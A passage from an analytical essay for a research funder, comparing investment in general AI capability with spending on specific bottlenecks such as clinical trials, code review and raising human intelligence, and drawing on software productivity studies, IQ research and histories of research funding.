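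- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Reed's point about missing practice data is similar.
- **Complexity.** In chaotic systems, small errors grow so fast that even a huge increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly.
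- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments can delay or block technologies that work.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei thought these limits would be tightest at first. Only physical laws are absolute, and over time intelligence could be used to get around most of the other limits, for instance by developing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, building an instrument that collects the missing data, or improving how hospitals run trials.

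In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei forecast that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. The forecast assumes "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and run as millions of copies. It would direct experiments as well as analyse data.

His argument rests on a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and better microscopes. He estimated that biologists make about one of these a year, and that together they drive more than half of the field's progress. He thought more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it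 to edit genes.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. An overlooked discovery looks obvious in hindsight, and people who have made one breakthrough also get more money and better students for the next. Amodei did not expect a hundredfold increase, because some experiments have to follow others and researchers rarely get everything right the first time.

Much of his forecast depends on doing many things at once. Amdahl's law limits how soon one drug can be ready, but with enough laboratories and patients, a thousand teams can develop a thousand drugs in the time one team takes to develop one. But if safety tests, trials and review took nine years, only candidates found in the first year would reach patients within the decade. The forecast therefore depends on shorter trials as well as more discoveries.

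Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thought very effective drugs could realistically go from start to finish in about a year. But COVID-19 vaccines were unusually easy to test, because infections were common and came within weeks, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and governments paid for doses in advance. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia might have to wait years for the first clear difference between groups, however well the drug worked. Amodei acknowledged this problem for drugs against ageing, and hoped for measurements that would predict the result early.

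Amodei's forecast can't be tested yet, because the 5 to 10 years start only when powerful AI exists. In 2024 he thought it might arrive as early as 2026. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition of powerful AI and treats it as still to come. Claude falls well short of that definition, though by Anthropic's own index it led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August.

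Early experience with weaker AI looks more like the third column of the table than the last. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for a lung disease. It chose the candidate in early 2021 but did not publish results from a phase II trial of 71 patients until June 2025.

The AI researcher François Chollet goes further than Amodei, suggesting in posts that the economics blog Noahpinion quotes that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He doesn't claim that people have reached that point. If he is right, greater intelligence will provide fewer ways around the other limits than Amodei expects, so those limits will matter for longer.

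### Research or ordinary work

Amodei expected AI to do much of its good through research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that most of the economic value will come from automating ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett agree that automating all research would be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they think automating everything else would add more.

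They start with how much research has contributed to past growth. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development and another 0.2 to public research, together about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment. They also estimate that a 1 per cent increase in all labour raises output about five times as much as a 1 per cent increase in research.

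These figures matter less to a funder who wants cures than to someone who wants economic growth. An EA Forum commenter on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* points out that curing cancer would be worth far more to people than its effect on economic output. The past share of research also doesn't show what would happen if research suddenly became much cheaper.

Epoch's other argument applies to medicine. Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks that an official American survey lists for medical scientists and judged that AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. Writing articles was among the six, but preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials were not.

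If all 14 tasks took equal time, an AI that did those six instantly would make a medical scientist 1.75 times as productive. The result depends heavily on how the tasks are classified. Erdil and Barnett also ruled out planning studies, developing new methods and investigating the causes of disease. If an AI could do those three as well, the figure would rise to 2.8. Neither number is a forecast, because the tasks don't take equal time.

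The EA Forum reply argues that companies may automate research early because researchers are expensive, a brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones, and there is little regulation. But the argument is mainly about AI research. Medical research involves more physical work and much stricter rules, so it may be automated later, as Epoch expects.

Epoch's argument is therefore against relying on reasoning alone, not against general capability. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to speed up science mainly by automating work outside research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. Broadly capable AI and robots could relieve shortages that would remain if AI could only reason, however well.

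### How slowly people adopt new tools

Better AI also does little for a hospital that hasn't adopted it. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion spreads the products, first to early adopters and then more widely as people adapt their habits and organisations. A model that scores well on tests may still make an unreliable product, so faster invention may not speed up the other two stages. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

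An obvious reply is that capable enough AI could do much of the adapting itself, and could learn a company's procedures faster than the company could train its staff. How much this helps is clearest in programming, where AI has advanced furthest and people can measure output at several stages.

### From written code to used software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer active in the same calendar week one year earlier. Drawing the comparison group from a year earlier reduced the risk that its members were privately using AI too.

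They measured output at successive stages. Developers save code in small bundles called commits, and submit larger changes as pull requests, which colleagues check before merging them into the project. A release is a finished version for users. The table shows output after developers adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

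| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after their release had not. Either the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them.

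To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues used a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking. If AI multiplies the earlier output by $A$ and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

- $\theta$ is how much the stage depends on the earlier output, as a share between 0 and 1.
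- $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At 0, it can't do so at all.

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues estimated a $\sigma$ of 0.25, which makes the limit tighter. The next table gives $G$ for a stage that depends equally on the two inputs ($\theta = 0.5$).

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Earlier output doubles | Earlier output rises tenfold | Earlier output is unlimited |
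|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |

At the estimated elasticity, doubling the amount of code brings most of the gain that unlimited code would. But the model holds human effort fixed at every later stage. In practice, people who spend less time writing code can spend more time checking it, which would raise the limit.

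The study may also understate the final benefit, because it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and some of the extra code may lead to releases later. Developers chose whether to adopt AI, so part of the increase in coding may come from new projects that prompted them to try it. But this bias would have to differ greatly between stages to explain why code grew so much more than releases.

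*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company in more detail. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 to compare each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

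The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, but not all of the increase was due to AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same months, is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result is clearly different from zero, though these methods probably miss some of the growth that comes with experience.

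Old code held back the gains. Output rose by 44 per cent in projects the company had created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, which could be chance. He and colleagues compare this slow adaptation to the spread of computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had reorganised their work. Ten months is much quicker than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the company made software and had an unusually large budget and strong support from its managers.

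Code review soon became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

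AI took over part of the checking within months, which gives some support to Amodei's view that intelligence finds ways round a bottleneck. It is still unclear whether this did any harm. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, but the records don't show how many faults reached customers or how well anyone still understood the code. He and colleagues also counted pull requests, which Demirer and colleagues found had grown far more than releases.

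Human review seems to be falling elsewhere too, but only among some developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for author. Among the developers who relied most heavily on automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Some of the difference between them and other developers therefore existed before the AI tools.

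### When to spend on the scarce input

Amdahl's law leads to a simple rule for choosing between the two routes. Write the time a project takes as

$$T = \frac{a}{s} + b$$

where $a$ is the number of years of work that AI can speed up, $s$ is how many times as fast it has become, and $b$ is the number of years that AI leaves unchanged. Cutting the first part by 1 per cent saves 1 per cent of $a/s$, and cutting the second by 1 per cent saves 1 per cent of $b$. The second cut is therefore worth $b \div (a/s)$ times as much.

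For the drug in the earlier table, $a$ is 4.5 and $b$ is 9. At the original speed, a 1 per cent cut in the later stages saves twice as much time as a 1 per cent cut in the search. Once AI has made the search ten times as fast, it saves 20 times as much as a 1 per cent cut in the remaining search time. At that point, doubling the search speed saves less than three months, while a 10 per cent cut in the later stages saves almost 11.

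If other people are paying to improve AI, the funder gets the faster search for free, and each improvement makes money spent on trials more valuable. General capability is still the better purchase if it is cheap enough or if it also shortens trials. For example, if every 1 per cent gain in AI capability also cut the later stages by 0.1 per cent, a direct 1 per cent cut in those stages would be worth less than seven times as much as the capability gain, instead of 20 times.

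A targeted purchase of this kind can still help with many goals. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several treatments for COVID-19 in ordinary hospitals, with procedures simple enough for busy staff. It started in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Most trials can't be as quick, because dexamethasone already existed and patients' outcomes were clear within a month. But a permanent network of hospitals ready to run trials would help with most of the funder's twenty diseases, whichever team or AI system found the drugs.

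Money can't buy some scarce inputs, such as the years needed to follow patients, although research might find a blood test that predicts the outcome. Some shortages may also end without the funder's help. A company that had hired and trained many more code reviewers in 2025 might have found that AI could do much of their work by the time they were ready. It is safer to invest in patients, time and public consent, because better AI is less likely to replace them.

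Work usually piles up waiting for the scarce input. If promising drugs are waiting for trial places, the funder should pay for more places. If hospitals are ready to run trials but have few drugs worth testing, ideas are the scarce input, and better researchers or better AI will help more.

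## Raising human intelligence

When a shortage of good ideas limits progress, the funder can try to make researchers more intelligent instead of waiting for better AI. Most evidence on how to do this comes from IQ tests, which have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 1 in 740 scores 145 or more.

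### Schooling

Clever pupils tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling exaggerates the effect of schooling on intelligence. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines 28 studies, with over 600,000 participants in total, that used three methods to get around this problem. The last column allows for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results.

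| What the studies used | IQ points per extra year | Allowing for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier test of the same people | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Laws that lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Birthdays on either side of the school-entry date | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The largest figure comes from children of about 10, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether that gain lasts into adulthood. The gains from longer compulsory schooling do seem to last, since they were no smaller in people of 71 than in people of 18. They also don't seem to depend on a child's background. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found no sign, among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, that richer children or those with genes linked to higher scores gained more from school.

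Rich countries spend more than $10,000 a year on each pupil, so if a year of school raises IQ by two points, each point costs at least $5,000. Pupils also learn other things for that money.

Researchers already have about 20 years of education, so the effect of university matters more to the funder. Studies usually estimate this effect by adjusting for a childhood test score. But one test measures ability imperfectly, so the adjustment removes only part of the head start that people who go to university already had. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in British data and found a gain of only 0.4 points a year, with somewhat more of it in the first two years.

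An extra year of study also takes up 2.5 per cent of a 40-year career. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom, 2008) cites one estimate that each IQ point is associated with 2.1 per cent more income for men and 3.6 per cent more for women. If research output rises at the same rate, a gain of 0.4 points adds about 1 per cent, which is less than the 2.5 per cent lost. People study for what they learn, but more years at university are a poor way to raise intelligence.

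### Iodine

The thyroid needs iodine to make hormones that a baby's brain depends on before birth. In a 2013 review, Bougma and colleagues estimated that iodine deficiency lowers young children's IQ by about 7 to 10 points. The economists Feyrer, Politi and Weil estimated that iodised salt, which American companies began selling in 1924, raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine. They inferred this indirectly from military records, so the exact figure is doubtful.

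Where people lack iodine, adding it to salt is a far cheaper way to raise intelligence than schooling, costing about 5 cents per person a year. But nearly nine in ten households worldwide already use iodised salt, and in a trial in India and Thailand, giving iodine to mildly deficient pregnant women did not improve their children's development. Bostrom saw a similar opportunity in infant formula and wanted research on which nutrients it should contain.

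Some people who want much cleverer researchers consider gains like these irrelevant to that goal. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, strongly supports getting rid of lead poisoning but says it won't do much to raise humanity's maximum intelligence. Such gains could still greatly increase the number of very able people. If a deficiency lowers a region's average to 92, only about 1 person in 4,900 scores 145 or more. Raising the average to 100 makes it 1 in 740, more than six times as many. This assumes everyone gains equally. Those children would also still need good schools and a way into research.

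### Stimulant drugs

Drugs work within hours, so there is no need to wait for children to grow up. Bostrom reported in 2008 that drugs typically improved performance on some test tasks by 10 to 20 per cent. Memory techniques can improve performance by 1,000 per cent, but only in narrow tasks such as memorising lists. A drug might help with everything that relies on working memory.

Later trials in healthy adults suggest smaller gains. Roberts and colleagues combined such trials in 2020 and found an average improvement of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate (Ritalin), 0.12 for modafinil and no clear effect for amphetamine. These gains would be about 3 and 2 IQ points, and they last only until the drug wears off.

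The drugs may not help at all with harder problems. In 2023, Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults each of these drugs and a placebo on different days, and asked them to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On the drugs, people tried harder but chose worse moves. This result falls well short of the drug Bostrom imagined, which would improve cognitive performance by 1 per cent.

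Bostrom partly blamed regulators, who license drugs to treat diseases and so give companies little reason to look for ones that help healthy people. But biology may be a bigger obstacle. Benson-Tilsen describes "Algernon's law", which holds that if a change to the brain could easily have evolved but didn't, it would probably have hurt survival or reproduction in some way. Some of these changes could still be worth making, because their drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that used more energy would be a serious disadvantage in a famine but not in a modern city.

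### Choosing among embryos

Couples who have in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Choosing the embryo with the highest score gives an expected gain of

$$G = \frac{15}{\sqrt{2}} \; r \; i_n$$

- $G$ is the gain in IQ points over an embryo picked at random.
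- $r$ is how well the score predicts differences between siblings: the number of standard deviations of ability that go with one standard deviation of the score.
- $i_n$ is how far the best of $n$ embryos is likely to be above average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.
- The $\sqrt{2}$ allows for the fact that siblings' genes differ less than those of unrelated people.

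The next table shows the gain for three values of $r$.

| Embryos | Near-ideal score ($r = 0.71$) | Nucleus's claim ($r = 0.44$) | Older scores ($r = 0.17$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 4.4 |

The near-ideal column matches the estimates in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). Going from one embryo to ten gains more than going from ten to a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection on its own might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using evidence from 2016 and 2017, put the upper limit at 9 points for selecting the best of ten embryos.

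Real scores are much less accurate, especially within families. Children with high scores tend to have better-off parents, so some of a score's apparent accuracy comes from the effect of the home. That effect can't explain differences between siblings that a score predicts, because siblings share a home and parents. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins and found that only about half of the prediction held within families. The best scores it cites explain 11 per cent of the differences in cognitive ability between unrelated people, a correlation of 0.33. Halving that correlation gives the last column.

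The American company Nucleus claimed a much better score in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company advertised a gain of 14 IQ points, but that is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, or 7 points, which is still about double the estimate published in *Cell* in 2019 of 3 points for ten embryos (2.5 for five).

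The claim rests on Nucleus's own analysis, which covered siblings of European ancestry and predicted scores on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had advised doctors in December 2025 not to use polygenic screening yet. The essay *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* also objects that such predictions are inaccurate and confounded, meaning they mix up the effects of genes with other influences. Testing a score on siblings removes much of the confounding but doesn't improve the score's accuracy.

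Most couples would gain less than the best-of-ten figures suggest. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) reports that many have two or three viable embryos per cycle, and the one they choose may not lead to a birth. IVF accounts for only 2.8 per cent of American births. Even if embryo selection raised the IQ of all those babies by 5 points, the average for all babies born that year would rise by 0.14 points.

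### Help from AI

AI assistance is available to adults now and costs little. In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks than those without it, worked 25 per cent faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent better. But on a task chosen because the AI was likely to get it wrong, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer.

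People who use AI may also get worse at working without it. Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These pupils did 48 per cent better than the others in practice, but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm. In Poland, experienced doctors found growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before they started using AI. After they had got used to its help, they found growths in 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop.

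Losing the ability to do a task unaided matters little if the tool is always available and reliable, as with calculators. It matters more when people have to check the AI's work, and checking is already a bottleneck in software. The funder could reduce the risk of losing skills by having researchers attempt a problem themselves before they ask the AI.

### Much larger gains

Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people with an IQ of about 205, seven standard deviations above average. Roughly one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so probably nobody ever has. His overview covers how this goal might be achieved and the obstacles to it.

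- **Brain emulation** means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Nobody understands the slower processes in neurons well enough, and partial success could lead to dangerous AI.
- **Editing genes in adult brains** would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it is hard to get the edits into enough cells without damaging them. By adulthood, many of the relevant genes have also done their work. An optimistic limit is 30 to 45 IQ points.
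- **Brain implants** have fewer than 10,000 connections, and a large effect on problem-solving would probably take over a million. Current electrodes kill more neurons than they record.
- **Transplanting neurons** would require risky surgery, and nobody can yet grow good enough neurons in the laboratory.
- **Germline engineering** means making a baby from a cell with many favourable variants, by editing or by repeated selection in the laboratory. The main obstacle is getting the cell's chemical markings, which switch genes on and off, into the state that healthy development needs.

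He expects only germline engineering to work. He estimates that laboratory selection could raise a polygenic score by 10 standard deviations. Existing scores predict only part of the differences in intelligence, so he multiplies this by about a third and gets a gain of about 50 IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom also thought that making eggs and sperm from stem cells could greatly increase the effects of selection.

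The 50-point estimate falls to about 25 with the within-family accuracy in the last column of the embryo table, and rises to about 65 with the accuracy Nucleus claims. The estimate also assumes that ability rises linearly with the score. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) found a linear relationship up to 3 standard deviations, but nobody has a score near 10. Fifty points is also less than half of the 105 an average child would need to reach Benson-Tilsen's target.

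### The wait for children to grow up

If parents choose an embryo in 2027, the child is born in about 2028 and could begin research at 22, in 2050. AI may be doing the research by then, so the gain from embryo selection depends on how long people are likely to remain useful as researchers.

Suppose screening costs $10,000 for a couple already having IVF and raises the child's expected IQ by 5 points. Among 1,000 such children, about 3.8 instead of 1.35 would score 145 or more. The funder would pay $10 million for about 2.5 more people at that level, or $4 million each. The table assumes that all of them do research for 40 years unless AI replaces them, and that AI has the same chance of arriving each year. The three dated rows roughly match the Metaculus, Ord and Forecasting Research Institute medians, although each of those forecasts is about a different kind of AI.

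| Median date for AI that replaces researchers | Chance people are still needed in 2050 | Expected useful years | Cost per useful year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 6% | 0.5 | $7.5 million |
| 2038 | 25% | 4 | $1 million |
| 2050 | 50% | 12 | $340,000 |
| Never | 100% | 40 | $100,000 |

Ord would expect more useful years than the second row shows, because he gives a 1 in 10 chance that AI takes more than a century to arrive. But even if AI never replaces researchers, the investment looks poor. The costs don't include salaries, and about 450,000 Americans already have an IQ of 145 or more, so it would be cheaper to persuade some of them to take up research. If parents pay for selection for their own reasons, the funder gains the extra talent without paying for it.

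Strong amplification could be worthwhile despite a longer delay. Benson-Tilsen very roughly estimates that one laboratory method would cost $100,000 per child, if scientists can get it to work. Suppose it is ready in 2037 and raises the average child's IQ to 150. Those children would start research in 2060. If the median date for AI replacing researchers is 2038, each child could expect to do about two years of useful research, at a cost of roughly $46,000 per year plus salary and a share of the development costs. The yearly cost falls to about $11,000 if the median is 2050 and rises to almost $600,000 if it is 2032. The investment therefore makes sense for someone who sees a good chance that AI will not replace researchers before 2060 and expects much larger gains than today's embryo selection can offer.

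### Smarter people before smarter machines

Some people would lengthen the time available by stopping AI development. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international ban on building superintelligence. They have also proposed using the time to make people smarter. In their view, superintelligence has to be safe at the first attempt, because a failure would kill everyone, and today's researchers can't manage that, though much smarter people might. Smarter people would also be more likely than a machine to share human values, because they would start with human brains and upbringings.

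Benson-Tilsen likewise believes that people alive now can't work out how to make advanced AI safe, and that greatly increasing human intelligence is the only way forward. He adds that delaying AI "only helps if you have an out". On this view, a ban on AI would only postpone the disaster unless people also became smarter, and enhanced children would grow up too late to help unless there was a ban.

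The most obvious objection is that raising human intelligence would take too long. A ban would have to last until about 2050 for embryos that parents choose now, and longer for methods that don't exist yet. Dickens doubts that people can achieve even a pause. One reviewer of Benson-Tilsen's overview thought AI was more urgent and had assumed that little could be done to raise intelligence. But the reviewer also felt stuck on AI, and so wondered whether intelligence deserved more attention. Being stuck on AI is a good reason for some people to work on raising intelligence, but not for the funder to delay research on the twenty diseases.

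Another reply is that existing methods do too little. Five more IQ points would not enable an ordinary researcher to solve a problem no one else has solved. Benson-Tilsen agrees, which is why he wants seven standard deviations.

Apart from the moral objections to enhancement, unequal access would further limit its benefits. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* reports that polygenic scores work poorly for people whose ancestry is rare in the data, which means most people without European ancestors. Britain bans selecting embryos for intelligence. Bostrom noted that well-connected, well-informed people find doctors willing to prescribe enhancement drugs, while others go without. He thought the benefits to society might be large enough to justify subsidies for the poor, as with education.

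### Do higher scores mean better research?

All these estimates assume that someone whose IQ rises also gets better at solving hard problems. There is good evidence that natural differences in ability matter, even near the top. A long-running American study followed children who were in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at about age 13. Those in the top quarter of this group later earned more patents and published more scientific papers than those in the bottom quarter.

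Gains in intelligence that people produce deliberately may not be general. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015) followed about 1,100 Scots who took tests at 11 and again at 70. The results best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills rather than the general ability that all the tests share. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Taken literally, this would mean the average person in 1900 had an IQ of about 70 by modern standards, which hardly anyone believes.

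Genetic selection may increase research output more than schooling does, because it aims to reproduce the natural differences in intelligence that are associated with patents and papers. But the children born through it are still too young to do research, so this effect has not yet been observed.

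## What past research programmes show

There is no record yet of what enhanced children or fully automated laboratories can do, but governments have had to choose between general and directed research since the Second World War, and researchers have tried to compare the results. Most of this evidence concerns basic research, which people do to understand something, and shared tools such as DNA sequencing machines. Both are only partial stand-ins for general capability, because a discovery about crystals helps only with problems that involve crystals, while a cleverer researcher can work on almost anything.

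### Two studies with opposite answers

In 1965 the US Department of Defense began Project Hindsight to find out how much its research had contributed to better weapons. Teams of engineers and scientists compared 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile and a night-vision scope, with their predecessors. They then traced the new technology back to "events", each a new idea and the work of testing it. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 710 events.

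The teams classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only two events came from undirected research, done without any particular use in mind. In 61 per cent of cases, the researchers had been trying to meet the needs of a specific weapon or system.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's undirected research, responded by commissioning *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced the history of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen solid). It concluded that all five originated in undirected research.

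| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 mostly civilian innovations |
| Events | 710 | about 340 |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | about 70% |

Each agency's study gave most of the credit to the kind of research that the agency had most reason to defend. But the results also depended on how far back the researchers looked. The history of ferrites in TRACES begins with work on crystal chemistry in 1895, and computer makers first used ferrites in the early 1950s. A team that looked back only 20 years would have missed the crystal chemistry. Hindsight's data also support this. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more, about as far back as the teams looked.

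Counting only the last 20 years before each innovation would cut the undirected share of events in TRACES from roughly 70 per cent to about half. Of every 100 events, roughly 70 were undirected research, 20 were research for a particular purpose and 10 were development work. Twenty years before the innovation, 70 per cent of the undirected events had already happened, compared with 38 per cent of the purposeful ones. That leaves about 21 undirected events, 12 purposeful ones and at most 10 from development in the last 20 years.

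Half is still much more than 0.3 per cent, so the look-back can't explain the whole difference. Hindsight studied improved versions of existing weapons, which rely more on engineering than new products do. TRACES stopped counting once each innovation appeared, whereas Hindsight included work done while engineers were developing the weapon. The two studies also used different categories, so the creation of a new material could count as technology in Hindsight and as undirected research in TRACES.

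### What counting events leaves out

Both studies gave every event the same weight. In Project Hindsight, the transistor counted for as much as a small improvement to a fuse. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, warned against using its results to dismiss basic science. He thought people who wanted a tougher amplifier but knew nothing of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor.

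Hindsight also left out most of the general capability that the engineers already had. More than 90 per cent of the contributors for whom the project had information held degrees in science or engineering. Isenson thought that a major benefit of undirected research reached weapons through this education, because students learned Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations at university and used them for the rest of their careers. A count of events since 1945 would not include that benefit.

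Project Hindsight is better evidence about what happens during directed work. Sherwin and Isenson's summary in *Science*, *Project Hindsight*, reported that better weapons came from many innovations combined, only 10 per cent of which existed when engineers designed the earlier weapon. For the Minuteman II missile, about 60 per cent of the innovations came after development had started. In at least three other projects, officials went ahead because they had been wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, and people learned what was missing by doing the work, as with smallpox.

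The spending figures also favour directed work, at least for the goal it was aimed at. Between 1945 and 1963, the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent $6 billion or $7 billion. The department paid for about 85 per cent of the events, so its spending produced three to four times as many events per dollar. Because most of the other money had other purposes, this shows that research aimed at weapons improves them more than research aimed at something else, but not that it improves them more than raising the ability of all researchers would.

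Neither study can show how often directed or undirected research succeeds. Both started with inventions that worked and traced the research that led to them, so they left out directed projects that failed and undirected research that nobody used.

### A natural experiment in medical research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, provides stronger evidence because chance partly decides which research it funds. Most of its 27 institutes and centres specialise in a disease or part of the body. Committees of scientists score the grant applications, and each institute funds its applications in order of score until the money runs out. The last application funded is therefore almost as good as the first one rejected.

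Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used an institute's funding cut-off to separate the effect of money from the promise of the research. They looked at the 25 applications on each side of the cut-off. A research area with ten applications in that range could expect five grants, so if it got seven, it had a windfall of two. Windfalls in one year did not predict windfalls in the next. They would have if the areas that received them had simply been more promising.

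They then counted patents by private companies that built on research in each area, including patents for other diseases. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents, or one for every two or three grants. The estimate allows for public money replacing research that companies would otherwise have funded. It is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from about zero to 5.4, but estimates that used all the variation in funding were similar or somewhat higher.

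Few patents lead to cures. By one of the paper's calculations, $10 million of NIH funding leads to about 0.007 more approved drugs, which implies $1.4 billion per drug. That makes the funder's hypothetical price of $100 million per cure look very low.

The most useful result for the funder is that much of the benefit went to diseases other than the one the institute was funding. The same $10 million produced about 1.4 patents for the funded disease and 2.2 for other diseases. These are separate estimates with overlapping categories, so they don't add up to 2.7. The share for other diseases is therefore about 60 per cent, or just under half in the estimates that don't rely on windfalls.

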